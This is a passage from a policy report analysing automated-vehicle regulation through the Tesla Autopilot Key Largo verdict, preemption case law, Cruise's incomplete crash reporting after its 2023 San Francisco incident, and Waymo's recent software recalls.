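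Tesla's February 2023 recall of Full Self-Driving raises the same doubt. It covered about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic rules, for example by going straight from a turn-only lane. NHTSA's 2025 investigation also concerns traffic violations. The later errors may have different causes, since Tesla has rewritten much of the software, but the recall evidently did not lead Tesla to eliminate this kind of error before NHTSA had to step in again.

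Wansley's proposal to restrict where a system operates goes further than anything Tesla did in 2023. It would have addressed Autopilot's use on unsuitable roads. NHTSA had noticed this problem in 2022, when about a quarter of the 106 crashes it had reviewed closely seemed to result mainly from conditions that the owner's manual warned about. The restriction would not have prevented the sixteen collisions at emergency scenes, which all happened on suitable highways, where a better check on the driver's attention was needed.

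An early review of Autopilot's technical design could have addressed both problems before any crashes happened. A reviewer would only have needed to ask how the car could tell that its driver was watching the road, and whether it would let drivers use Autopilot on roads Tesla had not designed it for. But the NTSB had raised both points by 2017, and Tesla says NHTSA rejected the NTSB's recommendations in 2020. If so, NHTSA might also have approved Autopilot unchanged in an early review.

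### The crash at Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on in a Tesla Model S he had owned for about three months. He was on Card Sound Road, a two-lane road that is unlit for most of its length and where drivers and pedestrians often stop at the side. The cruise control would not go above 45 mph on such a road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and travelling at about 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

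The car's computer had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no warning and did not brake. Autopilot switched itself off, with only a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before impact.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later testified that he knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job, but that he had expected the car to avoid hitting a parked one. In three months Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the final drive it had already locked him out once. Because the car had sensed his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, the attention check did not detect that he was looking at the floor.

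Mary Cummings, an expert on autonomous systems who testified for the plaintiffs, thought Tesla's 2023 remedy would probably have prevented the crash, because it would probably have suspended McGee from Autopilot that day. Another expert for the plaintiffs did not rely on this argument, and McGee could have dropped his phone while driving without Autopilot. But his 23 lockouts make Cummings's opinion plausible. If she was right, the recall came more than four and a half years too late to save Benavides Leon.

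### How the plaintiffs obtained the car's data

The family sued in April 2021. To show what the car had detected, the plaintiffs needed a package of data that Teslas normally send to the company after a crash. They began asking for it in May 2023. Tesla replied that it had searched its servers and that the car had never sent the package. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered all the data. The experts also found that the car had sent the package to Tesla after the crash and that Tesla had it all along.

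The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. In the same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence of this. She concluded that Tesla had been negligent in failing to find the data, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

Even without bad faith by the manufacturer, the plaintiffs needed well over a year, several hearings and their own specialists to get evidence it already held. The data-sharing rule in the hypothetical cyclist example would help victims whether a company was dishonest or careless.

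### How a jury judges a design

Florida law gives a jury two ways to find a design defective. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Neither test requires the plaintiff to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

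The jury then has to decide whether the defect was a substantial factor in causing the injury, though it need not be the main cause. Under Florida law, the jury also judges a product by what engineers knew when the company made it, so Tesla's 2023 software could not by itself prove that a 2019 car was defective. Meeting industry standards counts in a company's favour but is not conclusive.

The plaintiffs focused on three missing features: a restriction on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups in support of Tesla's appeal, argues that none of these features was standard in 2019 and that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash.

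That argument is strongest for braking. Braking for objects beside the road would cause more false alarms, which Uber had tried to avoid in Tempe, and one of the plaintiffs' experts never concluded that the emergency brakes should have come on. The argument is weaker for the other two features. The plaintiffs presented evidence that General Motors already blocked its rival system, Super Cruise, on unsuitable roads, and Cummings testified that other carmakers watched the driver's face. The NTSB had also recommended both kinds of safeguard two years before the crash. A feature need not be common for its absence to be a defect; otherwise, an entire industry could avoid liability by agreeing not to adopt it.

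Tesla had won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the Key Largo case was the first in which the victims were outside the Tesla. They had not agreed to any of Tesla's warnings and had no chance to supervise the car.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee, who had already settled and was not on trial, 67 percent. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* describes the verdict as the first to find Autopilot defective. The jury put the harm at about $129m. Tesla's share was $42.6m, with $19.5m for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1m for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200m in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. The damages against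 Tesla therefore totaled about $243m, nearly twice the harm the jury found. The theory of deterrence would justify this only if many such victims never recover anything.

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

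Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, argues that Tesla cannot have committed either because it followed industry standards, kept improving its warnings and was less to blame than the driver. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also back Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court upholds liability, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170m. The Foundation's alternative, a one-to-one ratio, would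 reduce it to about $85m.

The plaintiffs presented evidence that Tesla had promoted Autopilot heavily, recorded McGee's misuse and kept letting him use it. The promotion included a 2016 video in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. The verdict therefore did not punish Tesla just for offering driver assistance. Tesla's supporters warn that large awards will still discourage carmakers from offering new safety features. That risk is real, especially when a jury sees one terrible crash and none of the crashes that a feature prevented.

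A robotaxi company could not blame a driver for two-thirds of the harm, so a similar verdict could leave it paying all the compensation unless another road user was at fault.

### What the trial revealed

NHTSA had published overall crash patterns and concluded that driver checks were weak. The lawsuit added a detailed account of one car and one driver. It revealed that the car had detected the Tahoe without warning anyone, that it had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times, and that a driver could undo a lockout by briefly stopping. Tesla's experts acknowledged that owners mostly learned to use Autopilot by trial and error. The record also includes a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) believed the car could drive itself.

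However, the trial did not clarify how the software worked. Cummings could not say whether Autopilot had prevented the emergency brakes from working or whether the brakes had failed on their own, because the two systems depend on each other in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. Judge Bloom ruled that Cummings did not have to explain the failure, because an expert can testify, without knowing why, that a car fell short of what a reasonable consumer would expect. This makes it easier for victims to sue and is probably fair to them. But because a jury can decide a case about technical design without anyone outside the company understanding that design, other developers may learn little about how to avoid the same fault.

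The verdict also came too late to produce the remedy, because Tesla had changed Autopilot through the recall some 20 months earlier. Pending lawsuits may have made Tesla more willing to make that change. The trial added compensation, punishment and a public record.

Tesla could have prevented even that record by settling. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60m settlement and that dozens of similar cases were pending. In mid-2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over Full Self-Driving before a jury could decide whether that system was defective. Settlement terms are usually confidential, and court orders often bar the other side from sharing internal documents that the company has handed over. Uber's settlement after the Tempe crash had the same effect, but the NTSB published its own account of the software.

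A settlement can still deter, because the company has to pay. But NHTSA and other carmakers may learn nothing from it, and later victims may have to gather the same evidence again. A rule requiring companies to give NHTSA the safety evidence from any settled case would preserve much of what a trial reveals, while keeping the amount paid private.

### How federal rules can block a lawsuit

Tesla faced a jury partly because no federal standard specified how a driver-assistance system must check that its driver is attentive. If NHTSA had written one, Tesla might have argued that it preempted state law, so a Florida jury could not demand something different. Ex ante regulation can therefore weaken ex post regulation, depending on how Congress and the agency write the rules.

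The Safety Act bars states from setting standards that differ from federal ones, but it also has a savings clause. The clause says that complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury claims. It does not, however, protect every such lawsuit from being blocked by federal law.

The Supreme Court decided otherwise in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had seat belts but no driver's airbag, and she argued that the missing airbag was a design defect. The federal standard then let manufacturers choose among several kinds of passive restraint and phase them in gradually. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the savings clause did not protect a lawsuit that would frustrate the purpose of a federal standard. The Department of Transportation had deliberately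 sought a mixture of devices, partly because it feared another public backlash like the one against the seat-belt interlock. A jury verdict requiring airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) had the opposite outcome. Thanh Williamson died in a 1993 Mazda minivan while wearing a lap belt with no shoulder strap. The federal standard let manufacturers install either type of belt in her seat, so Mazda argued, as Honda had, that its choice was protected. The Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit because the department had left the choice open mainly to avoid the higher cost of shoulder belts at those seats, not to preserve variety.

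The two cases differ in the government's reasons, which a carmaker's engineers and a victim's lawyer may both find hard to interpret. Suppose NHTSA now let companies monitor drivers with either a steering-wheel sensor or a camera. If it said it wanted both methods in use so it could compare them, a company that chose the wheel sensor might defeat a lawsuit like the one over Key Largo, but if it said only that cameras were expensive, the lawsuit could probably go ahead.

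Premarket approval can block lawsuits more completely. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the device in 1994, and federal device law bars states from adding safety requirements that differ from federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that a jury's finding of defective design would be such a requirement. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own rules, for example by making a device that differs from the approved version.

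The Court gave weight to how thoroughly the FDA had examined the device. A full approval took the agency about 1,200 hours on average. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a lawsuit proceed over a pacemaker part that had gone through a type of review that took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether a new device resembled an older one. NHTSA expected to spend 953 hours on an AV STEP application, which is close to the FDA's average for a full approval. But the programme would probably not have blocked lawsuits in the same way, because it was voluntary and the Safety Act has a savings clause.

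The case for giving up lawsuits in exchange for approval depends on how good the review is. If NHTSA approved a driving system without noticing that it could not tell when the driver was looking at the floor, and the approval blocked lawsuits, victims would have neither a safe design nor a way to recover their losses. The company would also have less reason to look for faults after approval, when most of the evidence comes in. A developer could fairly reply that it is unreasonable for a jury to punish a company for using a design that an agency approved in detail.

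Congress could require approval before deployment and still let injured people sue. The law on prescription drugs, unlike the law on medical devices, has no clause that expressly preempts state requirements, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court let a patient sue over the warnings on a drug that the FDA had approved. If Congress required approval for driving systems and kept the savings clause, a company in Tesla's position could show the jury its approval as evidence that it had been careful, and the jury could weigh that against the 23 lockouts.

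## Cruise in 2023: what a company told its regulators after a crash

In the Key Largo case, the victims' lawyers struggled to obtain data that Tesla had held all along. Regulators can have the same trouble. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise had video of the whole event within hours, but two of its regulators did not receive it for well over a week.

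Cruise had passed a form of ex ante review that Uber never faced in Arizona. It held permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides whether self-driving cars may use the state's roads, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides whether they may carry passengers for money.

### Nine seconds at Fifth and Market

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned after the crash, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the CPUC, with parts of the engineering report blacked out.

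At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a woman entered a crosswalk against the signal. She had crossed the lane of an empty Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next lane when a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking. The impact threw her onto the Nissan and then into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled.

The Cruise software tracked the woman and the Nissan correctly, but it did not predict that either would enter the robotaxi's lane. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either.

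The car's next decision, to pull over, was much worse. Cruise had programmed it to make an emergency stop after some collisions and to pull over after less serious ones. The software used its latest record of the other object's position to determine where an impact had occurred. Just before the impact, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software classified the crash as a less serious side impact.

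The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then drove on with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre should have ended, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped 8.8 seconds after first hitting her, only because one wheel was turning differently from the others and the software treated this as a fault. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

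### What Cruise told each agency

At 3:45 am Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matt Wood, told colleagues in an online channel that the car had moved after the impact. Senior leaders discussed the dragging at 6:45 am. By then Cruise had issued a public statement that left out the dragging, and the leaders decided not to change the statement. Early news reports had blamed the robotaxi without mentioning the Nissan, and Cruise was intent on correcting them. Its staff kept telling reporters until the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

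Cruise planned to play officials a 45-second video of the whole event and answer their questions, but not to point out the dragging.

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 am | Video played over a poor connection; nobody raised the dragging | Not sent |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | Video failed before the car moved off again; Cruise did not mention the dragging | 1:40 pm that day |
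| DMV, 11:30 am | Cruise believed it had played the whole video; the DMV said the footage ended at the first stop | 13 October |
| CPUC, about 12:30 pm | Phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | Video played properly; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | Shown at the meeting |

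The last meeting shows that viewers could spot the movement when the video worked, which partly supports Cruise's claim that it expected questions. But by then Cruise knew that NHTSA had not seen the end of the video. Notes from the preparation meeting for NHTSA's call also record a company lawyer's view that the car's movement was the "Biggest issue candidly". The team had prepared an answer about it but did not give it because nobody at NHTSA asked.

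Cruise also had to send NHTSA a written report within a day, including "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it and sent it to three people for approval, including the lawyer with that view. None of them added the dragging. In its ten-day update, Cruise repeated the account and stated that there was nothing new. It described the dragging in a recall notice to NHTSA on 2 November and added it to the crash report the next day, after GM pressed for the correction.

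### Why California's permits missed the flaw

Before it could offer driverless rides in California, Cruise needed a deployment permit, the final stage of the DMV's permit process. To apply, it had to define its operational design domain, summarise its testing, show that it could pay $5m in damages, and certify that it was satisfied the cars were safe. It did not have to explain how the software would respond after a car hit someone.

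The rules required a car to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe, controlled stop when its driving system fails. Cruise told the DMV that the car pulled over after a collision to try to reach that condition. The manoeuvre that dragged the woman was therefore a safety feature, and it would have looked sensible on paper, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

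The flaw had not shown up in driving either. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. A review of the technical design might have found the flaw if someone had asked how the car would detect a person underneath it. Cruise's engineers raised that weakness the day after the crash and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify it.

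When a car on a testing permit crashed, the company had to send the California DMV a report with a written description. Cruise believed this duty did not apply to cars on a deployment permit, so it sent the DMV only an insurance form. If Cruise read the rules correctly, California required less information about crashes once the cars moved from trials to paid service.

San Francisco had urged the CPUC to set safety requirements at that last step, before allowing the fleets to expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The CPUC allowed the expansion anyway.

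### Why California could stop the cars within weeks

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. According to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), it can act immediately when there is an unreasonable risk to the public, and a suspension has no set length. Cruise could still test with a human at the wheel.

The DMV objected to both the car's behaviour and Cruise's account of it. Its rules let it suspend a company that has misrepresented safety information, which CBS News reported as one of the grounds for the decision. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a fix, and explain why it had not shared complete data at the start. The DMV did not have to prove a defect first, because the permit put the burden of proof on the company.

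NHTSA had not given Cruise any permission that it could withdraw. On 16 October, it opened an investigation into four incidents involving pedestrians, two of which it had found only through social media. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to install software that would have kept the car stationary after the San Francisco crash.

Cruise's recall came 17 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, compared with 28 months for Tesla's Autopilot. This comparison makes NHTSA look more effective than it was, because a recall did Cruise little further harm. The company had already lost its California permits and stopped its driverless cars everywhere else, whereas Tesla was still selling its cars while NHTSA investigated.

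The DMV revised its rules in April 2026. Its proposal from a year earlier would have required 50,000 test miles at each stage before a company could apply for the next, a requirement Cruise would easily have met. The proposal's more useful change would have let the DMV limit a fleet's size, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives, instead of choosing between a full suspension and doing nothing. After a crash like this one, the department could have kept a fleet off the busiest streets while engineers changed how its cars respond to collisions.

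### The inquiry and the penalties

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors. In January 2024 it blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not describe GM's. The firm credits GM with pushing Cruise to correct the record, so it would help to know what GM knew and when.

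Cruise later admitted to more than its lawyers had found. In November 2024 it accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The office agreed to defer prosecution for three years, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

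Cruise had an interest in both accounts, since it paid for the inquiry and made the admission to avoid a trial. A plan to deceive NHTSA doesn't fit the events very well, because Cruise sent the agency the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report. But carelessness does not easily explain why people who knew about the dragging left it out of a report that asked for post-crash details.

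NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5m civil penalty on Cruise in September 2024. The *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report every 90 days, for at least two years, on where its cars drove, their traffic violations, its material software changes, and the safety benchmarks it used to decide whether to expand. These reports resembled what AV STEP would have collected from companies that volunteered, but NHTSA could demand them from Cruise only as part of a settlement.

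The CPUC accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days and settled for $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The three agencies' penalties totaled about $2.1m.

### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise had to report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021. Older rules required carmakers to report some deaths and injuries, but only quarterly and only after someone alleged a defect, and the reports did not identify vehicles with automated systems.

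The order applies to companies that NHTSA names, 106 of them in 2026, including carmakers, software developers and robotaxi operators. It covers crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect that June.

| Type of crash | Rule when Cruise crashed | Rule since June 2025 |
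|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | Report in one day, update on the tenth | Report in five days |
| Airbag deployment | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report in five days | Report in five days, for automated driving systems only |
| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Report the next month | Report the next month if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

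Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA instead tried to reduce the work of complying with it, and estimated in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) that the paperwork would fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. It argued that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA investigators often did not follow up for several days. Companies had also complained that rushing made reports less accurate.

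The Cruise case gives little reason to object to the longer deadline. Cruise knew about the dragging long before it filed its first report, and another week did not improve the second. Dropping the ten-day update may matter more, because the update gave someone a fixed occasion to reread the original report. A company now has to update a serious crash report only when it learns something materially new about one of nine listed items. Read literally, that rule might not have required an update from Cruise, which already knew about the dragging it had left out.

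Because of the $1,000 threshold, NHTSA will no longer see minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi. Most of these crashes probably provide no information about the software, but many of them together might. If drivers keep hitting one company's cars from behind, the cars may be braking for no good reason. The cheapest of those collisions would often be the most numerous.

### Three details that companies can keep from the public

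NHTSA publishes most of what companies report. A company may ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. The 2025 amendment kept these exceptions, which Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) had already described.

Companies can reasonably argue that these details may expose trade secrets, since a precise account of what the software detected, and when, could help a competitor. They might also write more frankly for NHTSA engineers than for newspapers and opposing lawyers. To limit overuse of confidentiality, the order requires a company to mark the specific words it wants to hide and justify the request, which NHTSA can refuse.

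Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) supported renewing the order but objected to the exceptions, particularly for the written account, which helps researchers and the public understand how a crash happened. The Cruise crash makes that objection persuasive. If Cruise had reported the dragging and NHTSA had allowed it to hide that sentence, the public version would have looked much like the misleading report Cruise actually filed. Outsiders also need the other two items, the software version to tell whether crashes rose after an update and the operational design domain to tell whether a company's cars stay within its own limits.

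A narrower exception would protect most of what companies have legitimate reasons to hide. NHTSA could let them withhold how the software reached a decision but require them to publish what the vehicle did, including any movement after the impact. Bystanders can see a vehicle's movements, so it is difficult to call them a trade secret. In 2026, however, NHTSA reviewed 14 public comments on the order and kept it unchanged.

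### When the company holds the evidence

NHTSA learned about the dragging from the full video the day after the crash, although the written report did not mention it. The DMV and the CPUC had no copy of the video that day, and the DMV says it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Prompt access to the recording was therefore more useful than the duty to describe the crash. The Standing General Order still requires only a form, however, and NHTSA has to request the recording separately.

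A rule could require companies to send the unedited video and the vehicle's log with every report of a death or serious injury. In the Cruise case, this would have given all three regulators the main facts without relying on an employee to mention them. The agencies would need secure storage and staff able to read the data, and the privacy of passengers and bystanders would need some protection. These demands seem manageable if the rule covers only the worst crashes.

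Even that would leave investigators dependent on the company for its internal records. Quinn Emanuel had full access to Cruise's files but could not establish which video Cruise had played for the DMV, because a forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. More than 100 employees had opened the database of scene photographs, but it did not record who had looked at which picture. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that they were complete.

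Outsiders supplied some of the missing information. A Cruise engineer noted that anyone could compare the car's video with footage on social media and work out that the car had moved. A local politician told *Forbes* about the dragging, and the magazine published the first report of it on 6 October. This crash happened in the centre of a large city, with witnesses and several public agencies involved, but after a crash on an empty road at night, the company's own records might be the only evidence.

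### Whether withholding information pays

The federal penalty for breaking the reporting order builds up daily, at up to $27,874 per violation under the 2025 rates, with a cap of about $139m for a related series of violations. Cruise left its first report uncorrected for 31 days and its second for a little over three weeks. At those rates, the maximum for the two reports would be about $1.5m, almost exactly what Cruise paid. NHTSA did not explain how it reached its figure, and the settlement also covered Cruise's earlier reports, four of which it had to amend. Still, the calculation suggests that a company that hides one fact about one crash for a month would face a maximum penalty far below the $139m cap.

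A company can gain much more by staying silent. On the day Cruise briefed the DMV about the crash, its managers were also due to talk to the department's director about expanding its San Francisco fleet.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a suspension would cost a company $100m and that reporting a crash honestly carries a 40 percent chance of suspension. Honesty then costs $40m on average. If the company stays silent and the regulator finds out, suppose that the chance of suspension is still 40 percent and the company also pays a $2m fine, so discovery costs $42m on average. Silence is then cheaper than honesty unless the chance of discovery is above 95 percent. If withholding information always leads to suspension, discovery costs $102m, and silence is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is below 39 percent. The threat of suspension therefore gives the company a much stronger reason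 to be honest than the fine does.

Larger fines would also help, and so would penalties for the people responsible. The federal charge was against Cruise alone, although 11 employees involved in the briefings left the company. Britain has created specific criminal offences for withholding safety information about automated vehicles.

Regulators can also encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for an honest report. If an honest report led to a temporary limit on the fleet that cost the company $10m, and discovered concealment still led to suspension, the company could expect to save money by concealing the facts only when the chance of discovery was below about 10 percent. This is a good argument for giving regulators the power to impose the partial restrictions that California proposed.

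Cruise probably did not calculate its chances this carefully. Its staff gave NHTSA the video and showed it to city officials, but omitted the dragging from reports to agencies that were likely to find out anyway. Heavier penalties do little to deter such confusion, which is another reason to have the recording sent automatically. Cruise lost more when GM stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024 than it did from the fines or the recall. GM cited the cost of expanding the business and growing competition.

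## Waymo in 2025 and 2026: software recalls across a large fleet

GM's exit left Waymo as the leading operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. Recalls ought to work better for Waymo than they did for Tesla, because Waymo owns every car and can trace a fault through its own records and update the whole fleet wirelessly. It has also filed recalls over faults that had not hurt anyone. But on two occasions its cars kept making a mistake that the company had told NHTSA it had fixed.

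### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended the stop arm on its side. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car pulling out of a side street and turning across the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists media reports as the prompt.

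Waymo had already found a problem on 22 September, when its monitoring flagged a car that had slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then driven on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had long programmed its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove off to clear the way.

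Waymo sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. By then its cars had received 12 citations over the fault, and none had hit anyone. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after the work was complete. The filing put the cause on public record and committed Waymo to a remedy that NHTSA could later check.

The remedy does not seem to have been enough. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district counted 19 illegal passes in the school year that began in 2025, five of them after Waymo had assured it that software updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Texas officials asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and it refused (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). More incidents followed in Austin in January 2026,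 and the NTSB is investigating them. Human error also contributed in at least one case. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes how a remote operator in Michigan, whose job was to help cars in confusing situations, misidentified a school bus.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars to determine whether the remedy for school bus safety violations was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March, but a citation depends on somebody recording the violation and acting on it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public cannot see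 the total count, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell as the fleet grew.

A track test with a parked bus would have been cheap, but it could have caught the fault only if Waymo had to repeat it for each software release. A car that passed in July 2025 would still have held that pass in September, when the fault entered the software. Because the fault appeared only in certain circumstances, the test would also have needed several runs, perhaps with another priority vehicle behind the car.

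A reviewer of the technical design would also have had a reasonable chance of finding the fault, by asking what could make a stopped car set off again. NHTSA asked Waymo questions of this kind in December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded every relevant design change since March 2020, Waymo's method for recognising stopped school buses, and an explanation of the software's decision in each incident, with video showing the paths it had planned and predicted. It also asked how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is needed to compare Waymo with human drivers. NHTSA can evidently examine technical design in detail, but here it did so seven weeks after opening an investigation and more than three months after the release that caused the fault.

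### Driving into closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025, according to Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The first known construction-zone failures came five months later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions; Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
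| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | New software reaches the fleet; freeway service begins to resume on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes; Waymo updates the software again on 6 November |
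| 9 November | Three more cars enter lanes that cones had marked as closed |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, of 4,488 cars |

Waymo found these failures itself, at least at first, through a committee that reviews field incidents. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also enabled its remote staff to help more. The repair came eleven weeks after the first event and lasted about three months.

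The autumn incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It is unclear whether the three cars in the table were the ones that most alarmed California. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction zone on US 101 on 5 November, whereas *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a recall notice according to which three cars were in closed lanes a few days after the 6 November update.

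California's DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". It had suspended Cruise's whole fleet, but it did not do the same to Waymo. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV changed Waymo's permit to exclude freeways and that the cars kept serving city streets. The order applied only in California, but Waymo soon stopped freeway driving everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas.

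Waymo has no permanent remedy yet for the November recall, so its interim remedy is to stay off freeways. After a recall over flooded roads earlier in 2026, it tightened weather limits on 3,791 cars while it worked on a repair, as NHTSA noted. Both measures shrink the operational design domain until the software improves, which is how Wansley wanted NHTSA to use recalls. On freeways, though, the state acted eight days before Waymo filed with NHTSA.

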